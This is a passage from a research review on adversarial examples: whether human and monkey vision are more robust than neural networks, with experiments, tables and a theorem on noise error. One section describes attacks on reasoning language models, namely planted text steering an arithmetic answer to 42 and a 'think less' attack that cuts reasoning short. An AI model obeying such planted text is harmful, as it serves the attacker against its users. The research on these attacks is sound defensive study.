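Signals from the eye travel through a series of visual areas in the brain, each responding to more complex patterns than the one before. This one-way sweep, called feedforward processing, can support a rough decision in about 150 ms. The brain also does a great deal of recurrent processing, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones and neurons within an area influence each other. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones. When a mask appears a few hundredths of a second after the picture, its signals replace the picture's in the early areas before much feedback can act on them.

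The ten networks had no feedback, so a picture passed through each layer only once. For this reason, some researchers compare one pass through a network to a human glimpse, and the Google team expected short exposures to make people behave more like networks. The comparison is rough, because masks weaken feedback but probably don't eliminate it, and because one of the networks had 152 layers, far more successive steps than neurons can complete in 150 ms.

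A 63 ms glimpse is also too short for eye movements, since people normally shift their gaze only three or four times a second. The pictures were 14.2 degrees wide, so people saw only about a tenth of each one sharply, which put them at a disadvantage compared with an ordinary network.

Participants had two seconds to answer but couldn't look at the picture again. The time limit therefore restricted looking much more than thinking, and an error under it may reflect the conditions more than what the person knows (in psychologists' terms, performance more than competence).

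### With no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task online with 50 people who could take as long as they wanted. These people got 13.5% wrong with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. The 4.6-point difference is within the 4 to 9 points found in the hurried experiment, so the claim that people err only in a hurry is, taken literally, false. The reason may be mundane, though, since the team acknowledges that the perturbations may have hidden useful parts of the animals. An error rate of 8.9% on cats and dogs with unlimited time also suggests that some people were careless, but carelessness should raise both rates about equally.

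Their three main experiments used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and a different task. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, participants couldn't choose by identifying it, so even a faint influence from the perturbation could show in their choices. Someone unaffected by the perturbations would choose each version half the time.

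| Experiment | Example of the two versions | Participants | Average bias above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the omelette with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the omelette pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

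The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets. Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In Experiment 2, the less cat-like version might just have been blurrier. Experiment 3 matches the perturbations' size and grain, but one may still be easier to see than the other, so the team checked separately that people weren't simply choosing by how distorted the pictures looked. Experiment 4 is the most convincing, because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, which a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures can't explain. However, the question is silly, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

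People's bias grew with the perturbation budget. At 2 grey levels, people in Experiment 4 chose the version that the search had pushed towards the category they were asked about 52% of the time. If each budget had the same number of trials, the average across 4, 8 and 16 levels is roughly 56% to 59%. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk by one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) puts the bias at 2 levels at 2 to 3 points. The human effect is real but much smaller than the effect on a network that the search hadn't used, which made the choice that the perturbation favoured 85.3% of the time.

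A perturbation's effect on people depends on the type of network used to make it as well as on its size. A fifth experiment, with 396 participants and a perturbation budget of 16, compared two versions of a picture, both perturbed toward the same category. One was made with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and the other with self-attention networks, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly. People chose the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. Its perturbations contained more edges, which may be why they worked better. The blur layer that had seemed to help in 2018 made no reliable difference.

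None of these results show that the perturbations changed how people label an image. When people had to classify single pictures, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, and that people still see the original object clearly. The paired experiments show that perturbations have a small influence on which image people pick when forced to choose, but they are not evidence that people mistake omelettes for cats.

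They also do not show that looking longer protects people from every perturbation. Gaziv and colleagues used robustified networks to search for perturbations, and these disrupted people's answers at exposures from 100 to 800 ms.

### Extra processing for networks

If time helps people, it might also help networks. Some designs can spend longer on a difficult picture, but a standard classifier can't, because it passes every picture through the same layers once.

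Recurrent vision networks apply the same layers in repeated rounds. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes recurrent networks that ran for more rounds on heavily corrupted pictures. They handled 15 types of corruption better than feedforward networks did, and one with 24 rounds beat a feedforward network of equivalent depth. But these were ordinary corruptions, like those bad weather or a poor camera might cause, and not worst-case perturbations found by a deliberate search.

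There is also some evidence from white-box attacks, though it concerns motion estimation. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026), repeated refinement made RAFT, a network that estimates how things move between video frames, more robust. FlyNet, a model based on the wiring of a fly's visual system, is also recurrent, but it updates only once per frame, so it never processes the same input twice. It was less robust under every attack than two similar models with different connections. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence, but it does show that recurrence alone isn't enough to make a model robust.

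The other way to add processing is reasoning. Some large language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can write more of them on request. The computation a model uses while answering is called inference-time compute. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In one task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore planted text meant to make them answer 42. In this and many other text tasks, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though nobody had trained them against these attacks. Longer reasoning did little to prevent attacks where it was unclear what counted as breaking the rules.

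Zaremba and colleagues also devised a "think less" attack, which makes a model easier to fool by getting it to cut its reasoning short. This is probably the closest equivalent to a masked glimpse for a reasoning model. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust when attackers can see the intermediate steps.

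Pictures were a harder case. An image-reading version of o1 labelled 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16 grey levels to fool Google's Bard chatbot. With the most reasoning, its error rate fell only from 46% to 39%, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

Their own experiments suggest why. Three related models labeled the same 200 photographs from a list of 30 labels, first directly and then after describing each picture in words.

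| Model | Adversarial training | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning helped the two robustified models about as much on perturbed pictures as on clean ones. For the standard model, the gain on perturbed pictures was about half the gain on clean ones and was not significant under the team's strict test. Using a larger model didn't close this gap. With 1,000 labels to choose from, reasoning raised the accuracy of a standard model with 90 billion parameters from 27.0% to 27.5% on the perturbed pictures.

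The same pattern appeared under a white-box attack with a budget of 64 grey levels. The team added computation crudely, by repeating an instruction that should help the model resist the attack. Five repetitions raised the average number of search steps needed to fool the most robust model from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the standard model.

The problem seems to be that a model can reason only about its vision component's output. Given a perturbed photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, LLaVA described an abstract image of a person swimming. The team passed this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, which answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. In another test, a reasoning model with a standard vision component mentioned a weevil's snout four times, concluded that the snout was absent, and gave the wrong answer. With a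 more robust vision component, the model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning.

These were early or mostly small models, and stronger ones may do better. But this kind of extra processing is like thinking hard about an image remembered from a brief look, whereas people with more time can also look again.

### What the time limit explains

A time limit might make people susceptible to a perturbation by cutting off processing that would have cancelled its effect, or it might only make an existing susceptibility easier to measure. A simple calculation suggests that the second possibility explains much of the 2018 result.

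Suppose that each look at a picture gives a person a randomly varying amount of evidence for the right answer, and that the person answers wrongly whenever the amount is below zero. If the evidence is measured in standard deviations of that variation, an error rate of 25%, about the rate for unaltered pictures after a glimpse, means that the evidence averages 0.67. A perturbation that lowers this average by 0.2 raises the error rate to about 32%, an increase similar to the one in the experiment.

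If the person looks long enough for the evidence to average 3, the same push of 0.2 raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.26%, or about one extra mistake in 800 pictures. Few experiments would detect that increase, even though the perturbation's influence hasn't changed.

The unhurried cat-and-dog task fits this account. The rise in errors from 8.9% to 13.5% corresponds to a push of about 0.24 on the same scale, so people with unlimited time made fewer mistakes, but the perturbation doesn't seem to have pushed them less. The comparison is loose because the hurried figures cover three pairs of categories and the unhurried ones cover only cats and dogs. In both cases, part of the push may come from the perturbation hiding parts of the image. Still, the result counts against the idea that brief viewing creates the effect.

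Defenders of the size disanalogy can still point out that unhurried people rarely mislabel a picture with a perturbation of 16 grey levels or less. That's true of the perturbations in these experiments, but extra time can't be the main reason. The hurried participants were already far more robust than the networks, as Elsayed and colleagues note in their slides. Compared with an upside-down perturbation, an upright one lowered people's accuracy by 4 to 9 points, while it made the version of ResNet-50 mislabel most of the pictures. So most of the human advantage was already present at 63 ms, before people could move their eyes and with little time for feedback. Some of that advantage may exist because the search for perturbations had ten networks to work on and no access to a human brain.

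## How large the gap is at matched perturbation sizes

The perturbations in the Google experiments came from standard networks. Gaziv and colleagues also searched for perturbations against robustified networks, then showed the same pictures to people and to networks. The gap in perturbation size depended heavily on which network people were compared with.

### The same pictures for people and networks

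The 119 participants saw pictures from nine familiar categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each picture stayed on the screen for 200 ms with no mask afterwards, and participants then chose one of nine buttons with no time limit. A few trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which let the team estimate how often each person answered at random and correct for it. Most people hardly ever answered at random.

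The networks were a standard ResNet-50 and three robustified versions, which had trained on perturbations with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The team searched for perturbations that would make each network misclassify pictures, using budgets from 0.1 to 50. For some pictures the team sought any wrong category, and for others a particular one.

Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people, while those from the network trained with a budget of 3 had a large effect. At a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time.

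People mislabelled 11.6% of the unaltered pictures, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong categories. Comparing the result with the 11% expected from random guessing understates it, because people don't guess when they see a clear picture of a dog.

The starting picture didn't matter much. The success rate was 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for pictures that began as random noise. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same perturbation budget, had no effect, so the search must have used that budget much more efficiently than a simple blend.

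The team compared people with a second copy of the network, trained from a different random starting point, rather than with the copy that had guided the search. This made the comparison fairer, because the perturbations had to transfer to both. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the second copy did to change their labels equally often. The true gap may be smaller, because a search that uses a network as a stand-in for the brain gives only a lower bound on human sensitivity.

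### Whether a budget of 30 is small

A defender of the size disanalogy can object that a budget of 30 is large. Gaziv and colleagues note on their project page that studies of adversarial attacks typically use budgets of 3 or less. A budget of 30 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 grey levels, and most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants could spot a change of 8.

In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues call a perturbation of size 30 small because random noise of that size barely affects people. According to their supplement, the noise raised the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, which is within the margin of error. The effect of random noise is a useful reference point but an odd way to define "small", because standard networks also tolerate random noise far larger than the perturbations that fool them, and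 they aren't considered robust.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) use a stricter standard in an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They point out that with an ℓ2 budget above 20, anyone can fool people by pasting another object into the picture, without using a network.

Pasting part of one photograph onto another changes it by a squared distance proportional to the area replaced. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 is enough to replace about (30/130)², or 5%, of the picture. That is a square of 52 by 52 pixels, which is large enough to show a small frog. A budget of 3 allows a square of only 5 by 5 pixels, which is too small to show one.

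Pasting probably doesn't explain the 90% figure, since a frog in the corner of a dog photograph leaves the dog visible. But the calculation makes it less surprising that some perturbation of size 30 can fool people. The results at lower budgets are more interesting, because people chose the target category more than 10% of the time once the budget reached about 9, which would allow a pasted square only 16 pixels wide.

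These results don't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture, which is limited to perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most 3.9. People didn't choose the target category even 10% of the time until the perturbations were more than twice that size.

### The gap for standard networks

Gaziv and colleagues describe a very large gap between people and the standard network, but they don't give a number for the network's threshold in their text. Other experiments give a rough idea of that threshold.

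Redgrave and Czajka's standard bird network mislabelled 99.85% of pictures after an attack with a budget of one grey level, which is an ℓ2 size of at most 1.5. For people, the perturbation had to reach an ℓ2 size of about 30, at least 20 times larger, before 90% of their answers changed. The comparison favours people, however, because the network had to tell 200 kinds of birds apart, which is harder than telling a bird from a crab, so a smaller perturbation can change the answer. The attack on the network was also a white-box search, meaning it had access to the network's internals.

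Wichmann and Geirhos's photograph of bananas is a better match in some ways, because they used a standard ResNet-50 and made it classify the photograph as unrelated categories such as "crocodile". The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of at most 3.9. At a size of 30, the search moved people to a chosen category 60% of the time, so the ratio of the two sizes is at least about 8. But this is only one photograph, and the attack was again white-box.

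A gap of roughly tenfold or more seems likely for standard networks. Measuring the exact ratio would require testing humans and networks on the same task, with the same kind of search for perturbations.

### Recordings from monkeys

Guo and colleagues compared networks with the brain by recording directly from neurons at 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex. This area is the last stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects, and it corresponds loosely to the layer just before a network's output. Each site is a small cluster of neurons around one electrode.

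The researchers couldn't run a white-box search on a monkey, so they fitted a robustified network to predict the responses of the recording sites and used it to search for perturbations. They showed the monkey the resulting pictures, refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days. The smallest perturbations had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second.

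They measured each site's sensitivity at a budget ε as

sensitivity(ε) = average over pictures of the largest response change found / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons, which fire in spikes per second, with network units, whose outputs are just numbers.

Unit responses in a standard ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their σ on average. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive, which fits the usual view that biological vision is more robust. However, units in two robustified networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites, even though only the search against the networks was white-box.

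Each site also fires more for some categories than for others. Guo and colleagues took pictures from a site's least preferred category and perturbed them until the site responded as strongly as it did to its most preferred category. This took an ℓ2 size of 2.5 for one example site and 4.0 on average across 17 sites. At a size of 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories, and the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like those categories at all.

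People would struggle to see the smallest of these changes. Guo and colleagues briefly showed 50 people pairs of pictures and asked whether the two were completely identical. With perturbations of size 1, they answered correctly 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which uses human brain scans, puts perturbations of size 5 below the threshold at which people notice noise. That size is apparently measured by the same norm, and the estimate comes only from pilot data.

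Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, moved from single sites to small populations. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys and designed perturbations to raise activity in a chosen pattern while leaving other activity unchanged. The average change in the intended direction was 2.7σ, which was 2.6 times as large as the unintended changes. A site's whole normal range is about 4σ. The team demonstrated the method by reproducing the MIT logo, column by column, as a pattern of activity while a monkey viewed sequences of pictures that imitated natural eye movements.

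The perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the team, but the team set no pixel budget and didn't test whether monkeys or people noticed them. These results therefore can't be placed precisely on a scale of perturbation sizes.

The choice of network used to find perturbations matters for neurons as much as for people. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* compares a standard and a robustified ResNet-50 that predicted the responses of a monkey's neurons to natural pictures almost equally well. Only the robustified one produced pictures that controlled the neurons precisely. A network that accurately predicts the brain's responses to ordinary photographs can therefore still be poor at predicting which small changes affect those responses.

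### Why a changed neuron is not a changed judgment

Guo and colleagues present their result as an apparent paradox, because primate vision seems robust while the neurons that support it are easily disturbed. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than it looks, or that the brain corrects the errors elsewhere, perhaps by combining the responses of many neurons.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is no paradox unless a few neurons determine the category. A system can be more robust or more fragile than its parts.

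For example, suppose a brain tells cats from dogs by adding up the activity of 1,000 neurons. A cat picture puts each neuron 0.1σ above its neutral level, and a dog picture puts each one 0.1σ below. The total is 100σ above neutral for a cat and 100σ below for a dog.

If a perturbation to a cat picture lowers one neuron's activity by 5σ, more than its whole normal range, the total falls to +95σ and the answer is still "cat". If a different perturbation lowers every neuron's activity by just 0.11σ, the total falls to −10σ and the answer becomes "dog", although no single neuron's activity is unusual.

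Gaziv and colleagues controlled about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex, which they say has about 10 million neurons. Their results fit this difference in scale. If a perturbation can push a site's activity outside its normal range while the picture looks almost the same, that site's activity can't by itself determine what the monkey sees. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to similar perceptions.

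In their comment, Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey wasn't fooled, but nobody tested this. The human experiments make the assumption plausible, since people rarely switched to a chosen category at sizes as small as 4. But those perturbations were designed to change a network's label, not a neuron's firing rate, so the experiments aren't a direct test.

The monkey recordings therefore show that the parts of a biological visual system can be about as sensitive as the parts of a robustified network, but not how large a perturbation would make a monkey mistake a dog for something else. Measuring that would require training monkeys to report what they see, then searching for perturbations that change the report.

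### The most robust networks

Adversarial training has improved since the networks in these experiments were trained. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten categories. The network correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

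Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the network. Average human accuracy comes to 90.46%, assuming people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly.

People make just over a third as many errors as the network on these pictures. Some of the human errors are not caused by the perturbations, because 32 by 32 pictures are hard to recognize anyway. The three people's accuracy on the 2,629 perturbed pictures was about 64%, roughly 25% lower than on the originals. By that measure, the perturbations account for about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points of human error.

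Many of the perturbed pictures no longer had a clear right answer. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers gave the same wrong label as the network, and some of the pictures clearly showed an object from the wrong category. The rest were ambiguous. It is debatable whether someone who labels such a picture by its new appearance has made an error.

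| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Robustified network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid pictures raises both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged. The human score was bound to rise, since the rule for removing pictures depends mostly on whether people got them wrong. The figures are uncertain because only three people were tested, all from the research team. The perturbations were designed to fool the network, so the human score of 90% doesn't estimate how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool people.

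Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger networks and more data will close the gap. They estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. They extrapolated from one training method, and a better method could make the estimate irrelevant.

The best results on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robustified networks, are only slightly higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 entries with standard networks. The table gives the most robust entry for each test as of July 2026.

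| Test | Budget | Correct under attack | Correct on ordinary pictures | Best standard network on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may understate what is now possible. Still, these networks perform far below humans. On CIFAR-10, the leading network gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, and on ImageNet it gets more than a third wrong even though the perturbations are limited to half the size. Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, where each of these networks does worse than the best standard network.

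### The thresholds side by side

The ℓ2 sizes below are for images of 224 by 224 pixels unless the table gives another resolution. Only the top two rows compare people and a network on the same task, with the same images and measure.

| System | What changed | ℓ2 size | Comparable with the top row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gaziv and colleagues) | About 90% of answers no longer match the original | 30 | – |
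| Robustified ResNet-50 (Gaziv and colleagues) | Labels change equally often | About 15, inferred from the factor of two | Yes |
| People (Gaziv and colleagues) | Over 10% of answers match a chosen category | About 9 | No, an easier goal |
| People, with perturbations from a standard network (Gaziv and colleagues) | Over 10% of answers match a chosen category | Not reached by 30 | No, an easier goal |
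| Standard bird network (Redgrave and Czajka) | 99.85% of labels are wrong | At most 1.5 | No, 200 similar categories and a white-box search |
| Standard ResNet-50 (Wichmann and Geirhos) | A photograph gets a chosen label | At most 3.9 | No, one photograph and a white-box search |
| Monkey sites (Guo and colleagues) | A site responds as if to its favourite category | 4.0 on average | No, neurons and not judgments |
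| Monkey populations (Gaziv and colleagues) | Activity shifts in a chosen pattern | No budget set | No |
| People and a robustified network (Bartoldson and colleagues) | People get 9.5% wrong and the network 26.3% | At most 1.74 at 32 by 32 pixels | No, tiny pictures and three people |

Standard networks are still fooled by much smaller perturbations than people are. Their rows in the table aren't well matched to the human ones, but only a very large correction would close a gap of around tenfold. People also barely react to the perturbations that fool these networks, even when the perturbations are far larger than the networks can withstand.

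The gap is smaller for robustified networks. People still need larger perturbations, by a factor of about two in the one family that Gaziv and colleagues tested, and they still make fewer errors at a fixed budget. But on this scale, the robustified ResNet-50 seems to be closer to people than to the standard ResNet-50, which differs only in its training. A change in training can remove most of the gap, which makes it harder to treat the gap's size as evidence of whether a system has human concepts.

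People and networks can draw the boundaries between categories in different places even when the gap in perturbation size is small. Reznik and colleagues designed images to make pairs of four robustified networks disagree. On these images, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

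The design forced the four networks to average 50% agreement with people, because with two labels and two networks that disagree, anyone who sides with one network contradicts the other. People could still have sided consistently with one of the four, but they didn't, even on images where all ten participants gave the same answer. Among the 17 other robustified networks, those that withstood attacks better did not match people detectably better, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest relationship.

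## Unequal searches for human and network errors

Most of the small thresholds for networks come from white-box searches, while the figures for people come from testing them on perturbations made to fool networks. This difference makes people look more robust than they may be.

### What each search can establish

Suppose a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 30 makes people call a dog a crab. The smallest perturbation that would do this is no larger than 30, and could be much smaller, because the search may have missed it. A human threshold found by transfer is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would work, which makes it a lower bound on how sensitive people are. Gaziv and colleagues say this of their own estimates, because the networks that guided their search are imperfect models of human vision.

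White-box searches also give only an upper bound on the distance to a network's nearest error. Finding the exact distance is computationally intractable, so researchers report the nearest error they can find. But they can search networks far more thoroughly than brains. In the monkey comparison, Guo and colleagues attacked each network unit from 100 random starting points, taking 250 steps from each, and kept the best result. For the monkey's neurons, they had to rely on a model to predict which perturbations would work.

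### How better searches changed the estimate

The 2.7-fold rise in the effect of the smallest perturbations on the monkey's neurons shows how much the search matters. Between the second day and the sixth, the set of recorded responses available to train Guo and colleagues' model grew from about 20,000 to about 100,000. The effect probably rose because the model had become better at finding what the neurons respond to, not because the neurons had changed. If the team had stopped after the second day, the neurons would have seemed much less sensitive.

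The choice of network made an even bigger difference for people. Gaziv and colleagues ranked five ways of pushing people towards a chosen category by the size of the perturbation each needed, from smallest to largest. The network trained with a budget of 3 came first, followed by the one trained with a budget of 10. Blending in another photograph, which uses no network, came third, ahead of the network trained with a budget of 1 and the standard network. An experiment that used only standard networks would have made the same people look almost immune to such perturbations.

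In later monkey experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, even a good model predicted stronger and more precise effects than the team measured. This might be because each monkey's visual system has its own quirks, the model is wrong about monkeys in general, or the team matched the model to the recorded neurons imperfectly.

To test the last explanation, they simulated a "digital monkey" from the model's own units, which ruled out the other two explanations. The ratio of intended effects to side effects was still five times lower than predicted, even with as much fitting data as ImageNet could provide. This ratio isn't a threshold, so we can't just divide the human threshold by five. But the result shows that a search can lose much of its power even when the underlying model is exactly right.

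Some errors may also be specific to one person. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte's suggestion that such weaknesses could stay hidden because it is hard to target an individual. In their own study, networks agreed with people less often on images that targeted them. The four robustified networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed to split other pairs of networks, compared with about 50% on images designed against the network itself. Part of that drop is built into the design, but in a simulation, a network that matched people's category judgments still scored over 85% on images aimed at it.

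### From noise errors to nearby errors

A mathematical result also gives reason to suspect that people have undiscovered errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that if a classifier makes even occasional mistakes on noisy pictures, it must have errors very close to most of them.

Suppose we add random noise to each of the n pixel values in a clear picture, drawing the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The noise has an ℓ2 size of about σ√n. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √n is about 388, so σ = 0.1 gives a size of about 39. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels a fraction μ of these noisy pictures.

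The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. This part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. If the clear picture is a distance d from the boundary, the noise carries it across with probability

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

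where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so d is 0.23. The noise is nearly 170 times larger than d, but almost all of it points in directions that don't affect the classification.

Real classifiers have curved and complicated boundaries, so Ford and colleagues turned to a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Imagine expanding the set of errors outwards by a distance ε in every direction, then asking what share of the noisy pictures it now contains. The theorem says that this share grows most slowly when the boundary is flat. For any set of errors at all,

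share of noisy pictures within ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), because Φ(0) = ½. At least half of the noisy pictures therefore lie within that distance of an error. In the example, half are within 0.23 of an error and 99% are within 0.47. Making the classifier more accurate barely changes these distances.

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | At least half of the noisy pictures lie within |
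|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

The theorem concerns noisy pictures, but the flat-boundary formula also worked fairly well for clear ones when Ford and colleagues tested it on real networks. With noise of size about 31 on a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network answered "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 from the clear photograph to the nearest such error, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial errors are about as close to clear pictures as we should expect, given how often networks fail in ordinary noise.

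### Does the bound apply to people?

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that Ford and colleagues' argument should apply to any classifier, human or machine. Since people sometimes make mistakes, it may be inevitable that they have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks. This suspicion is reasonable, but the theorem alone doesn't establish it.

The theorem assumes that each picture is either always misread or never misread, whereas people can answer differently when they see the same picture twice. Suppose people mislabel 1% of noisy dog pictures. If they always misread the same 1%, half of the noisy pictures would lie within 0.23 of a misread one. But in Guo and colleagues' discrimination test, people did no better than chance at noticing perturbations of size 1, and a change of 0.23 on top of heavy noise would be even harder to see. People can't reliably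 say "dog" to one picture and "crab" to another that looks identical to them. More likely, every noisy picture has about a 1% chance of being misread, because of lapses of attention or variation in the brain. In that case, there may be no fixed set of misread pictures for the theorem to apply to.

The right error rate to use is also hard to know. The theorem requires the error rate around a single clear picture, but the small rise in errors that Gaziv and colleagues measured with random noise is an average over easy and hard pictures. For a clear photograph of a dog, noise could cause almost no errors.

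Even with a fixed set of errors, the theorem measures distances from noisy pictures, so a classifier could satisfy it while being perfect within a distance of 10 of every clear picture and making mistakes 39 away. Ford and colleagues found a mild version of this in a robustified digit network, which resisted small perturbations better than a standard network but labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly in heavy noise, compared with 96.9% for the standard one. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) links error rates to nearby errors for clean inputs, but only for a simple synthetic dataset. Natural photographs may be arranged very differently.

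The nearby error might also be an unsurprising one, such as taking a noisy husky for a wolf. The theorem doesn't distinguish this from taking a husky for a crocodile. It would imply a nearby image that people take for a crocodile only if people saw crocodiles in random noise at least occasionally.

Finally, an error can exist without anyone being able to find it. The theorem gives a distance but no direction, and a picture has 150,528 values to change. Measuring how each value affects one person's answers to a single picture, with 100 trials per value and two seconds per trial, would take almost a year of continuous testing. The effects would probably be too small to detect.

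The formula is more useful for showing the limits of tests with random noise. If a person's boundary were flat and only 1 away from a clear picture, noise with σ = 0.1 would carry the picture across it about once in 10²³ tries. In practice, the picture would never cross the boundary at that distance or at a distance of 30. We therefore can't infer which distance is closer to the truth from the fact that random noise barely affects people.

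### Comparing transfer with transfer

A fairer test uses the same perturbations on people and on a network other than the one used to find them. Gaziv and colleagues got their factor of about two for robustified networks this way.

The test still isn't perfectly even, because their second network had the same design and training pictures as the first. Perturbations should transfer more easily to such a similar network than to a brain. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) shows how much the choice of network can affect transfer. The researchers fitted each of 14 standard networks and several robustified ones to predict brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The standard networks predicted the scans about equally well, but a perturbation of size 5 computed against one of them had little effect on the predictions of the others.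 Perturbations from robustified networks transferred better, though they still worked less well on other networks than on their source.

This means that perturbations made against one standard network can fail to affect other standard networks as well as humans, even though those networks aren't considered robust. However, the study was purely computational, and each perturbation came from one gradient step against one network. Perturbations found by searching against several networks at once, like those in the Google experiments, transfer much better between networks.

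The result also depends on how researchers set the budget. *FlyHack* (2026) tested perturbations that reverse the direction of motion a model detects, using models of a fly's visual system and ordinary convolutional networks. When each perturbation was scaled to the smallest size that fooled the model it was designed for, it transferred between fly models 15% of the time and between convolutional networks of the same size 29% of the time. With a fixed budget, the order reversed, with rates of 61% and 50%. A fair test should therefore compare people and networks across a range of budgets.

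### The case that people really are more robust

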